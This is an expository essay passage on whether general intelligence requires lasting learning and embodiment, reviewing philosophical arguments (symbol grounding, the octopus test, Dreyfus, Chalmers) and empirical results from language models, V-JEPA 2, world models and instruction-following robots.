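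The case for requiring lasting learning is much stronger for a system that has to work for a long time in a changing world. The argument for Laird and Wray's online learning requirement applies to such a system, and the theorems about memory support part of that argument. Lasting learning is therefore a plausible resource requirement for a general agent with a long working life, although regular retraining by engineers can replace some of it.

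A system can keep learning after deployment without changing its weights, by using notes and records of past attempts. In the comparison by Mirtaheri and colleagues, this worked better than changing the weights. Weight changes could still become necessary in practice for longer jobs, where the records grow too large to search well, or for skills that are hard to put into words, such as telling from a lift's rattle that it will soon fail. Sequences of 44 tasks or 90 steps are too short to show whether this happens.

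## The arguments for and against needing a body

A system can learn from experience only if it has some. Many researchers think the right kind of experience comes through a body, but they use the word "embodiment" for at least five different things:

- a physical body, with sensors and moving parts
- a simulated body in an artificial world
- a sensorimotor loop of any kind, in which a system acts, senses the result and adjusts its next action
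- sensory input without action, such as the view from a fixed camera
- grounding, a connection between a system's words or other symbols and the things they are about

| System | Physical body | Simulated body | Sensorimotor loop | Sensory input | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, on most accounts |
| Game character run by a neural network | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | In the things in the game |
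| Software agent using a screen and keyboard | No | No | Yes | Images of the screen | In files and buttons, otherwise disputed |
| Text-only model | No | No | Only in a conversation | Only if text counts | Disputed |

A text-only model that answers a single question has no feedback loop with its environment. In a long conversation it has a limited one, because its replies affect what the person types next. Whether text counts as sensory input depends on how a sense is defined. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, separates three things that people associate with senses: information from outside, rich experience, and representations that resemble what they represent, as a picture does. Text provides the first but arguably not the other two.

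In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a 2026 report on a workshop about neuroscience and AI, Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for generally intelligent agents. But they count simulated systems as embodied if they are autonomous and in a feedback loop with an environment through sensors and actuators. A game character could qualify, so the hypothesis doesn't imply that a machine needs a physical body.

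The embodiment hypothesis may not even imply that a machine needs a simulated body. A software agent takes in the screen and moves the mouse, which seems like sensing and acting. But according to the report, such feedback generally implies a body with a shape and physical constraints, which the software agent lacks. The hypothesis is controversial only if the software agent doesn't count as embodied, because otherwise it claims only that general agents must interact with something, which few people would deny.

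Fellous and colleagues also suggest that embodiment may be the key to moving from "simulated" general intelligence, which they think language models may already show, to "actual" general intelligence. Nobody can test this until someone specifies what an actual general intelligence could do that a simulated one couldn't. They would also need to explain why simulated intelligence doesn't count as actual intelligence, since they accept that a simulated body counts as a body.

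### Every known general intelligence has a body

Some researchers argue that general intelligence needs a body, mainly because the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies. They add that many animals are intelligent in the broad sense that their behaviour lets them learn, survive and reproduce in a changing environment. They also argue that evolution links the complex behaviour of animals such as chimpanzees to that of humans.

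Every known general intelligence has a body, but this would be true even if general intelligence didn't require one, because natural selection works on organisms, and organisms have bodies. Every known general intelligence also consists of living cells and needs oxygen, so anyone who infers a requirement from the pattern has to explain why it holds for bodies but not for oxygen. The broad definition of intelligence doesn't explain this. It makes a body hard to do without by including survival and reproduction, which aren't part of the ability to acquire competence across a wide range of tasks.

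In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi includes embodiment among his 23 constraints, but he concedes that the evidence doesn't establish the strong claim that a disembodied system can't be generally intelligent. He defends the moderate claim that a body provides some cognitive structures that training on language alone can't. His evidence includes Lakoff and Johnson's argument that people build abstract ideas from bodily experience. For example, we speak of grasping an argument and of prices going up.

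Bakshi also cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who proposed that bodily signals help people make decisions. Some of Damasio's patients could reason logically but had lost the use of these signals, and they made systematically bad decisions. They still had bodies, but brain damage had left them without a quick way to tell good options from bad ones. A generally intelligent machine presumably needs some way to do this too, but these cases don't show that it needs a body to do it.

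### Symbols defined only by other symbols

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room, answering messages in Chinese by following rules about the shapes of the characters. His answers might be perfect even though he knew no Chinese. He concluded that a computer that only manipulates symbols doesn't understand them either.

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them. He imagines someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more symbols, so she never finds out what any of them refers to. Harnad adds in a note that access to all of Chinese literature wouldn't help. He argues that a system's symbols have meaning of their own only if something other than more symbols or a human interpreter connects them to the world. A purely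 symbolic system has no such connection, so its symbols have meaning only for the people who read them.

To solve the problem, Harnad proposed that a system could store copies of the patterns that objects produce on its senses, which would let it judge how alike two horses are. It could then learn which features distinguish horses from donkeys and anything else it might confuse with them. He suggested that a neural network could learn these features by naming examples and receiving feedback. The word "horse" would then name a category that the system could recognise. If the system had grounded "stripes" in the same way, it could define a zebra as a horse with stripes and recognise the first one it saw. Most words could get their meaning from such combinations, so only a basic set would need a direct connection to the senses.

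Harnad's proposal for grounding symbols uses sensory input and feedback, but not a body. He expected motor skills to be as important as perception, but left them out of the proposal. He also pointed out that grounding is a problem for models of the human mind, not for AI in general. If ungrounded symbols can produce all the performance that AI developers want, he saw no reason to demand that the symbols have meaning of their own. He thought grounding might improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. But if general intelligence is defined by performance, his argument doesn't establish that grounding is necessary for it.

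It is also unclear whether the argument applies to language models. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) observes that Harnad aimed it only at symbolic AI, whereas Searle's criticism also covers neural networks. A language model is a neural network, but it learns from symbols. According to *What General Intelligence Requires*, Harnad argued in 2024 that language models don't understand language. He added that training them on pictures merely replaces the Chinese–Chinese dictionary with a Chinese–image dictionary, because the images are statistically encoded too. This is hard to reconcile with his 1990 proposal, in which a network learned names for sensory patterns, or with the fact that the human eye also converts light into encoded signals.

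Other writers reject how Harnad framed the problem. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) concludes from his scheme that symbols may get their meaning from other symbols. The zebra example shows that this can happen, but only because "horse" and "stripes" are already connected to the world. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) objects that the traditional problem has no solution as stated, because it asks how a system that at its core only manipulates symbols can acquire meaning, while assuming that manipulating symbols can never produce meaning.

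### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, adapt the argument to systems that learn from text. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can intend to communicate with it. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. These intentions concern things outside language, including abstract ones such as bank accounts or computer file systems. Text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that no system can learn the pairs from text alone.

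They illustrate this with two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who message each other by undersea telegraph cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict how one speaker will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It manages small talk well. When the other speaker describes a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because similar messages used to get that answer. The reply satisfies her only because she assumes that whoever wrote it understood her. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea what the words refer to.

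The weakest step is from "text contains only expressions" to "no system can learn the pairs". What people write depends partly on what the world is like, so patterns in text carry information about the world. Bender and Koller accept that language models learn a useful "reflection" of meaning. They argue that more text doesn't help because people keep having new things to communicate, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a system could instead learn regularities, such as what people can do with sticks and string, and apply them to requests it has never seen.

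Bender and Koller discuss a similar difficulty with a second example, a model that learns from all the Java programs on the website GitHub and then has to work out what a program will do. They argue that it can't learn this without examples of programs running. Critics pointed out to them that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what output a piece of code should give for a particular input. They reply that a learner must come equipped to recognise and interpret the tests, which gives it some grounding. It isn't obvious that a learner must come equipped in this way. A model trained to predict the next token has to predict the expected output whenever it reaches one in a test, and working out what the code does would improve that prediction even if the model hasn't been told that it is reading a test.

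In 2019 Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, an early language model, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models do much better, but they aren't a clean test of the argument because their developers also train them on images, human ratings and the results of running code. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn meaning from text combined with data of this kind.

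The octopus does have a body, with senses and eight arms, but its body doesn't help it answer the message about the bear. It lacks a connection between the words and the things on the islands. The thought experiment is therefore an argument for grounding, but it also shows that having a body doesn't guarantee grounding.

Bender and Koller present some evidence that interaction matters. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. Infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from short sessions with a speaker, but not from television or radio. These findings suggest that children need to interact with other people to learn a language, but a machine that learns differently, from far more text, may not.

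### Learning causes by intervening

Suppose it rains on 20% of days. A tenant in an apartment block carries an umbrella on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. The lift fails on half of all rainy days, because damp gets into the wiring, and on 5% of dry days. A robot that watches the lobby will find that the lift fails on 36% of the days when the tenant has her umbrella and on 6% of the others. It might conclude that hiding the umbrella would prevent failures. If it hid the umbrella, the lift would still fail on 14% of days.

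The argument for a body starts from the premise that a general agent must predict what its actions will cause. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has shown that observed patterns can't determine this without further assumptions. An agent can find out by intervening, as the robot would by hiding the umbrella. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and colleagues found that children as young as two discover causes this way. If intervening requires a body, a general agent needs one.

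But the robot could also find out without intervening. If it recorded the weather too, it could compare rainy days when the tenant had her umbrella with rainy days when she didn't. The lift fails on half the days in each group, so the umbrella makes no difference. This method works only if nothing else affects both the umbrella and the lift, which the robot would have to know or assume. An agent can also learn from other people's interventions. Most people know that penicillin kills bacteria without having tested it themselves.

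An agent that needs to intervene may not need a body. A software agent can change one line of a program, run it again and see whether the fault has gone. The argument therefore supports the need for some kind of sensorimotor loop, mainly for learning about causes that nobody has recorded. If the lift panel in a new building is undocumented, somebody has to press the buttons to find out what they do, but a machine without arms could ask a tenant to press them. Richens and colleagues' theorem also doesn't require an agent to learn the effects of its actions by acting.

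Knowledge of causes is also separate from grounding. *What General Intelligence Requires* points out that a system could connect every word to the right object and still know only which things occur together.

### Moravec's paradox and Brooks's robots

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. To explain this contrast, now called Moravec's paradox, he argued that evolution has refined perception and movement over a very long time, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and seems hard only because we aren't very good at it yet.

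Rodney Brooks, who had argued that the world is its own best model, thought engineers should start with machines that can move and react, before attempting language and reasoning. On his timeline, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, and humans appeared in the last 2.5 million years, less than 0.1% of that time. He inferred that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move around and react in a changing world. One of his robots had a layer of control that kept it from hitting things, another that made it wander, and a third that sent it towards distant places.

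The argument assumes that the abilities that took longest to evolve are the hardest, and that the later ones depend on the earlier ones. But reasoning may have evolved late only because few animals would have benefited from it. Later abilities do depend on earlier ones in animals, but Moravec's own observation suggests that they don't have to in machines. If a computer can do well on an intelligence test but can't cross a room, it doesn't need to be able to cross a room to do well on the test.

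Brooks replied that the reasoning programs of the time looked impressive because their programmers had already done the hard part, which was turning an untidy world into a few symbols. This was a fair criticism of those programs, but it applies less to a network that learns from raw images or ordinary text. Brooks's approach also has a mixed record. iRobot, the company he co-founded, launched the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002. The Roomba gets around furniture well, but it hasn't led to a machine that reasons.

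Moravec expected work on perception and movement to meet work on reasoning somewhere in the middle. Harnad disagreed and thought the only workable route was to start with the senses and build upwards. Developers of many recent robots started with models trained on text and images, then added control of a body. *What General Intelligence Requires* calls this order an inversion of human development. How well these robots work is therefore relevant to the dispute.

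The disagreement over whether general intelligence requires a body can also be about which tasks to include in the definition. If physical skill is one of the abilities that make up general intelligence, rather than the foundation for the others, a machine without a body falls short by definition, because it can't do tasks such as carrying a parcel upstairs. Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills out of their definition, so for them this failure doesn't matter.

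### Dreyfus on bodily skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, when most AI programs followed explicit rules. To apply a rule, a system has to recognise that the rule fits the situation. If it needs a second rule for that, it also has to recognise when the second rule fits, and so on. Dreyfus argued that skill ends this regress in people. A courier who finds an old man lying in the lobby sees, without consulting rules, that the parcel can wait. She can do this because she has a body, needs of her own and years of practice in dealing with the world. Dreyfus concluded that a computer without these would need endless rules.

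The regress is a serious problem for programs made of rules. Harnad describes a familiar failure, in which a program describes a scene sensibly but turns out not to "know" that a phone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room. But any mechanism that responds to a situation without consulting a further rule can stop the regress, and a trained neural network does this. Dreyfus would need a separate reason to think that only a body can produce the right responses. Some of his own examples don't support that claim, such as the chess masters he and his brother Stuart later described, who see a good move at a glance. This skill doesn't depend on rules, but it hardly involves the body either.

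Chalmers accepts that a system without a body can't fully know how to ride a bicycle, but he suggests that a vast amount of text may give a language model much of the background understanding that Dreyfus had in mind. Of the arguments for needing a body, Dreyfus's most directly concerns a body and needs like ours, so it supports a claim about human-like intelligence better than a claim about all general intelligence.

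### People born without a sense or a limb

People don't need to see colours to think about them. *Consensus Paper* (2023), a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many people blind from birth know that red is closer to orange than to green and can make causal inferences about colours. They learn this from other people's descriptions.

What blind people learn about colour differs somewhat from what sighted people know. Sighted people tend to judge red to be heavier than yellow. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age do too, but less strongly. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* (2026) notes that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about objects whose colour has no function.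 This may be because people have more reason to mention the colour of a stop sign than the colour of a mug.

These findings count against the view that each concept needs sensory input of the matching kind, but they don't show that people could do without sensory input altogether. A defender of embodiment can reply that blind people still touch, hear and move, and that these experiences ground the words through which they learn colour words. Blind people's brains also work differently from sighted people's. According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, a region that normally handles vision responds to language in people born blind, which may give them extra capacity for language.

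Another theory is that we recognise what someone else's hands are doing by unconsciously imitating the movement in our own motor system. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza reported in 2016 that people born without upper limbs understood hand actions as well as other people did. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* similarly reported that some people with facial paralysis from birth recognised expressions efficiently, although they had never been able to make them. According to the study, they may have compensated by developing unusually efficient vision.

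Later findings are more mixed. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* confirmed that people born without upper limbs recognise mimed hand actions as efficiently as others. Unlike the earlier study, however, it concluded that simulating a movement helps people recognise it in difficult conditions. In *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020) asked people whether pictures showed a left or a right hand. People born with one hand made more errors than people with two hands or people who had lost a hand later in life.

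A person can understand an action without having the limb that performs it, though having the limb seems to help a little. This is evidence against the need for a body of a particular shape, but it is weak evidence on whether sensorimotor loops are needed, because people born without arms still walk, turn their heads and often use their feet as hands.

### Minds with hardly any body

In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) propose building a "Helen-Hawking" model of AGI, named after Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed for much of his life. Such a machine would think at a human level without human-level senses or dexterity. It would still need some way to perceive and affect the world, but they think a screen, keyboard and mouse could be enough. If they are right, a general system needs a sensorimotor loop but not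 a physical or simulated body.

Keller and Hawking are weaker evidence against needing a body than they first appear. As Chalmers notes, Keller could touch, smell and taste, and she wasn't born deaf or blind. Hawking had full use of his body until early adulthood. A defender of embodiment can argue that both acquired their concepts through a body, even if they later needed it less.

That reply changes the requirement into one about a system's history. Suppose engineers train a network in a robot and then copy its weights to a server with only a text connection. The copy has never had a body, but it has everything the robot learned. A defender could answer that the copy's knowledge still came from a body, but the same is true, less directly, of a model trained on what people have written.

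The most extreme case is Chalmers's "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything, not even its own body. (In the eleventh century Avicenna imagined a similar case, a man created floating in the air, unable to see or to feel his own limbs, who would still be sure that he existed.) Chalmers argues that we can conceive of a pure thinker, such as an AI that thinks only about arithmetic, and that we should accept it as possible unless something rules it out. He considers several theories that might do so, including the theory that all thinking involves the body. In each case he finds it plausible that some thinking depends on the body or the surroundings, but not that all of it does.

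A pure thinker could prove that there are infinitely many primes and speculate that something outside it causes its thoughts. It couldn't fully grasp redness, pain or dancing, and it probably couldn't think about water or Barack Obama except through a description. Chalmers then considers a "pure thinker/talker", which receives and produces text but has no other senses. It could learn science and history from what people told it, though it still couldn't fully grasp redness. It could also refer to Obama, because the people who use his name are connected to him.

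Pure thinkers, which have no input or output, count against the claim that thought requires any of the five kinds of embodiment. But because they can't receive a task or report a result, they don't count against all five as requirements for general intelligence. The thinker/talker is more relevant there because it can do both with no physical or simulated body and no senses beyond text.

A defender can doubt whether conceiving of such a being shows that it is possible. Chalmers considers the objection that thinking might have a hidden nature that involves the senses, in which case a being without them would only do something that resembles thinking. He replies that a machine doing that would be roughly equal to a person who thinks. Even if he is right, he has shown only that general intelligence doesn't by definition require a body. He doesn't explain how a machine with finite data and computing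 power could acquire the thinker/talker's concepts, and he thinks it very likely that a human born with no working senses would never develop the ability to think.

The thinker/talker still has a kind of grounding through the people it talks to, who have bodies and connected their words to things by seeing and handling them. If that is enough, a machine's words can refer to the world indirectly, and the machine needs direct experience only for concepts such as redness that testimony can't fully convey.

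## What systems with and without bodies have shown

If a machine's words can refer to the world through people who have bodies, a language model should be able to answer many questions about smells, textures and movements correctly without having experienced them. Researchers can test this by giving models the questions that psychologists ask people.

### What language models know about sensation and movement

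In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales. More than 4,000 people had rated the words for two earlier projects, and the models received matching instructions. Seven scales covered general qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is and how easily people can picture it. Six measured how much people experience what the word refers to through each sense, including sensations inside the body. Five measured how much they experience it by moving the legs, arms, mouth, torso or head.

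People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with a person less than two people agreed with each other. Across four models and seven general scales, 16 of the 28 comparisons showed no sign that the model agreed less. The same was true of only 4 of the 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of the 20 for movement, and all six of these came from GPT-4.

Comparing one scale at a time can miss how concepts relate to each other. For example, pasta and roses both smell, but pasta is more like noodles overall. So the study also combined all the scales of each kind and compared which words each model and each person rated alike. Agreement was again highest for general qualities. For the OpenAI models, it was lowest for movement, while for Google's it was about equally low for the senses and movement.

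GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images. Of the 18 scales, GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on those closely related to sight. How closely a scale related to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Training on images probably helped, but the companies keep most details of training private, so outsiders can't separate its effect from that of other changes between the models.

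The gap may also be easier to close than the study's title suggests. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes later work in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' performance, though the models still had no bodies. Either the ratings gave them the missing information, or they already had it from text and learned to use it for this task. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) raises a related problem. If language already carries rich sensory information, it is hard to tell what senses would add to what a model learns from words.

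*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on abstract concepts such as justice. In one experiment, the models listed four properties or situations they associated with each of 293 abstract nouns. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: sensation and movement, emotions and inner states, social life, and mere word associations. The researchers then calculated how closely the models' mix of answers for each word matched people's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

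The best model reached 0.37, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. In a second experiment with different words and categories, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 0.91. The models produced too many word associations and too few emotions. They resembled each other more than they resembled people, and larger models did no better.

But the same models did much better when the experimenters asked them directly how strongly 751 nouns relate to colour, touch, emotion and 11 other dimensions. The best model reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people, and larger models scored higher. The models evidently have much of this information but don't mention it unasked the way people do. This difference is evidence against the claim that they think about abstract concepts as people do. It is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because a machine could solve problems about justice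 without first thinking of how injustice feels.

### Learning from video

People seldom write down what everyone can see, such as how a cup tips when someone pushes its rim, but video shows it. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a network at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video, with no text and no record of anyone's actions. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a type of design LeCun proposed in his 2022 blueprint.

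A network could learn from video by predicting missing pixels, but it would then spend much of its capacity on details that nobody could predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. V-JEPA 2 predicts an abstract description instead. Training repeats these steps:

1. Software divides a clip into small blocks and hides some of them.
2. An encoder, the part of the network that processes video, turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers.
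3. A predictor uses those lists to estimate the lists for the hidden blocks.
4. A second encoder processes the whole clip and supplies the target lists.
5. An algorithm adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference.

For the hidden blocks, the quantity to minimise is

| P(E(visible part)) − E′(whole clip) |

where E is the first encoder, E′ is the second and P is the predictor. There is an easy way to cheat. If both encoders gave every block the same list, the predictor would always be right and the network would have learned nothing. To prevent this, the algorithm doesn't adjust E′ directly. Its weights are a slowly moving average of E's past weights.

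This method saves effort by letting the encoder leave out whatever it can't predict, but some unpredictable things matter. For example, a robot needs to detect which way a tenant steps out of the lift, even though it can't predict this.

Assran and colleagues connected the encoder to a language model and tested the combined system on questions about videos. One test pairs each question with two almost identical clips that have opposite answers, and a system gets credit only for answering both correctly. The combined system scored 44.5%, a record for models of its size (about 8 billion weights). Guessing would score 25%, and people score about 93%. Watching video therefore taught the encoder things that helped a language model answer in words, but the system was still far worse than people at understanding simple physical events.

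### From watching to acting

At this stage, V-JEPA 2 can predict how a scene will continue, but not what a robot's movements would cause. The researchers therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people operated by remote control. The recordings included failed attempts and had no task labels. Each action consisted of seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for the gripper. The new predictor learned to estimate the next description of the scene from the current one and the action.

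To make the robot do something, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The encoder turns it into a description, and the system looks for the action a that minimises

| predicted description after a − description of the goal |

Suppose a description had only two numbers, and the goal was (5, 1). If the system predicts that one movement will lead to (4, 1) and another to (3, 0), those results are at distances of 1 and 3 from the goal, so it chooses the first movement. A real description has about 360,000 numbers. The system samples 800 movements, finds the best ones, samples again around those, and repeats this ten times. The arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new picture, and planning starts again. Each movement takes about 16 seconds to plan.

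The researchers tested this method on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the recordings. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that outputs movements directly instead of searching for them. Each figure is based on 20 trials, ten in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
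| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

On the six tasks with an object, V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 77 of 120 trials and Octo in 25. Octo had trained on far more robot recordings, over a million, so the amount of robot data doesn't explain V-JEPA 2's advantage. But Meta's researchers were testing their own system and had adapted Octo themselves, so an independent test might find a smaller difference.

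Surprisingly, the robot could pick up and place the box more often than it could grasp it, perhaps because the researchers also supplied photographs of two intermediate stages for picking and placing, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination. They also fixed how many movements the robot should spend on each stage. Planning the whole sequence without this help is difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. The system was also sensitive to the camera's position, and the researchers tried several by hand before finding one that worked. A delivery robot in an apartment block would have to work without people setting its intermediate goals or adjusting its camera.

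V-JEPA 2's training used more than 16,000 hours of video for every hour of robot movement. For simple tasks at least, a machine can apparently learn most of what it needs by observation and then learn the effects of its actions from a small amount of data. People controlled the robot arm when that data was recorded, so even this part of the training didn't come from V-JEPA 2's own actions.

### Generated worlds

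*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* describes two main uses for a learned model of the world. An agent can use it to plan its next action, as V-JEPA 2 does, or developers can use it to generate simulated experience for training a policy. Video generators look well suited to the second use because their output can stand in for camera input.

Video generators have been less successful at planning. Assran and colleagues adapted NVIDIA's Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video, to the same robot arm. It needed four minutes to plan each movement, so picking up and placing one object would take over an hour. In one laboratory, Cosmos failed every attempt at that task with both a cup and a box, while V-JEPA 2 succeeded 80% of the time with the cup and 50% with the box. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had used Cosmos to control a robot before, so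 this first attempt isn't a fair measure of what video generators can do.

In September 2026, World Labs, a company led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, announced a more versatile generator. According to *Atlas* (2026), the model can produce up to a minute of video from one or more pictures, with the user controlling the camera, and can reconstruct real places in three dimensions. The company says developers can use it to turn videos of real places into simulations for robots.

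But robots need training environments that behave realistically as well as look convincing. If the doors of a generated lift always open at the first press of the button, a robot that practises there won't learn to press again when they stay shut. *Towards General Embodied Intelligence* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises five earlier reviews of language models in robotics, two of which list weak transfer from simulation to reality as a problem.

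An agent can learn a task in a game without practising in the game itself. In 2025, Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their agent Dreamer 4 had learned to obtain diamonds in *Minecraft*, which takes a long series of steps. The agent practised only inside a model of the game learned from recordings of people playing, and it found diamonds only rarely.

### LeCun's case against language models

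LeCun left Meta in November 2025 because he wanted to build world models and thinks language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. He argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He also argues that language models predict likely words without knowing facts and keep no lasting memory of their experience, and that the physical world is too chaotic for methods designed for text (The News International, *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*).

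LeCun often supports the comparison with a child by calculating how much data each receives. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. In one version of the calculation, the eyes send the brain about 2 million bytes a second, which gives

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

This is about as much as all the text used to train a very large language model, more than a person could read in a lifetime.

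Bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, however. Most of what the eyes send repeats what they sent a moment before, and LeCun's own architecture is designed to discard much of the detail in video. A child born blind receives almost none of these bytes and still develops general intelligence. V-JEPA 2 was trained on over 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, yet it needs photographs of the intermediate stages to move a cup to another place. The child must have some other advantage, which could be acting for herself, help from other people or a better way of learning.

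In his objection about predicting words, he confuses what a model is trained to do with what it learns in order to do it. The experiments on Claude's J-space found that the model used intermediate concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The objection about memory is stronger, but it doesn't depend on whether a system learns from text or from video, and a robot whose weights never changed would have the same problem.

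LeCun's new company, AMI Labs (for Advanced Machine Intelligence), hasn't settled the matter. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* quotes AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, as saying that the company would start with fundamental research and would not have a product soon. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* notes that AMI had neither a product nor a research result of its own at the time.

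The closest thing to a result was VL-JEPA, an image and language model that LeCun and some of AMI's future engineers had published in December 2025. According to LeMagIT, it performed visual tasks about as well as slightly larger models and needed roughly a third as many steps to produce its output. This made it more efficient but did not give it a new ability.

In September 2026, Michael Rabbat, who worked on V-JEPA 2 and is now AMI's vice-president for world models, said the company was still in a "research and building phase". ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, adds that he wouldn't discuss product plans. The best evidence for LeCun's approach is therefore still the work he and his colleagues did at Meta.

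### Robots that follow instructions

Other developers have kept the language model and added control of a body. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction, and outputs movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2, published in 2023, shows the basic method. Its developers divided the range of each movement into 256 steps and gave each step its own token. If the hand can move up to 10 centimetres left or right at a time, each step covers about 0.8 millimetres. The model produces a token for each direction of movement, each rotation and the gripper, much as it produces words in a sentence. Software converts the tokens into commands for the motors, the arm moves, and the model receives a new image.

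RT-2 learns to control a robot from recordings of people operating robots. Given an image and an instruction, it predicts what the operator did next. Its developers mixed these recordings with ordinary images and text from the web so that the model would keep its general knowledge while it learned to move. When asked to pick up "the extinct animal", it chose a toy dinosaur, although no recording had taught it to respond to that phrase.

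RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time in tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which hadn't learned from the web. RT-2 could apply a familiar grasp to an unfamiliar object, but the web data didn't teach it any new movements, such as those needed to fold a towel.

In 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested a later model, π0.5, in three homes that it had not seen in training. The model controlled a wheeled robot with two arms, which did chores such as putting dishes in the sink and clearing a bedroom floor. It had learned from about 400 hours of recordings of such robots in roughly 100 homes, together with data from other robots and the web. The robot sometimes failed to open drawers with unfamiliar handles, blocked its view of a spill with its arm while wiping, or opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly. The tests are good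 evidence that such robots can work in an unfamiliar home, but weak evidence of how reliably they do so, because the company ran the tests and chose the chores.

Meta's results for Octo are a useful contrast, because another organisation tested the model in unfamiliar rooms and reported every failure. But they are a poor guide to newer models, because Octo is small, dates from 2024 and received photographs of the goal rather than spoken or written instructions. The three sets of results can't be combined into a single success rate for robots in unfamiliar places, because the tasks, robots and definitions of success differ. Two of the reviews that Yuan and colleagues summarise identify the lack of common evaluation standards as a problem in the field.

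The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026) describes the field's task as moving from narrow automation towards systems that generalise more widely. That seems right for robots, which do far fewer things than the language models inside them can talk about.

### Does acting improve reasoning?

If a body matters for general intelligence, and not only for physical work, learning to act should make a system better at tasks that don't involve its body. For example, a model that has handled thousands of cups might reason better about levers or liquids, or plan better in general.

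Most of the measured benefits have gone from web data and language models to robots, rather than the reverse. RT-2's knowledge of dinosaurs came from the web, and π0.5 did worse with unfamiliar kinds of objects when its developers left out the web data. PaLM-E planned better for robots when its training data also included general images and language. In the systems that Yuan and colleagues survey, the language model likewise interprets commands and makes plans for the robot.

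PaLM-E is one of the few models whose researchers also measured how robot training affected language. It harmed language performance, especially in the smallest version, but the language tests weren't designed to detect better reasoning about physical things. V-JEPA 2 doesn't show whether robot training improves such reasoning either. Its encoder stayed frozen while the new predictor learned from the robot recordings, so those recordings couldn't have improved its answers about videos. GPT-4 gave better ratings of visual concepts, but if images caused the improvement, it came from seeing rather than acting.

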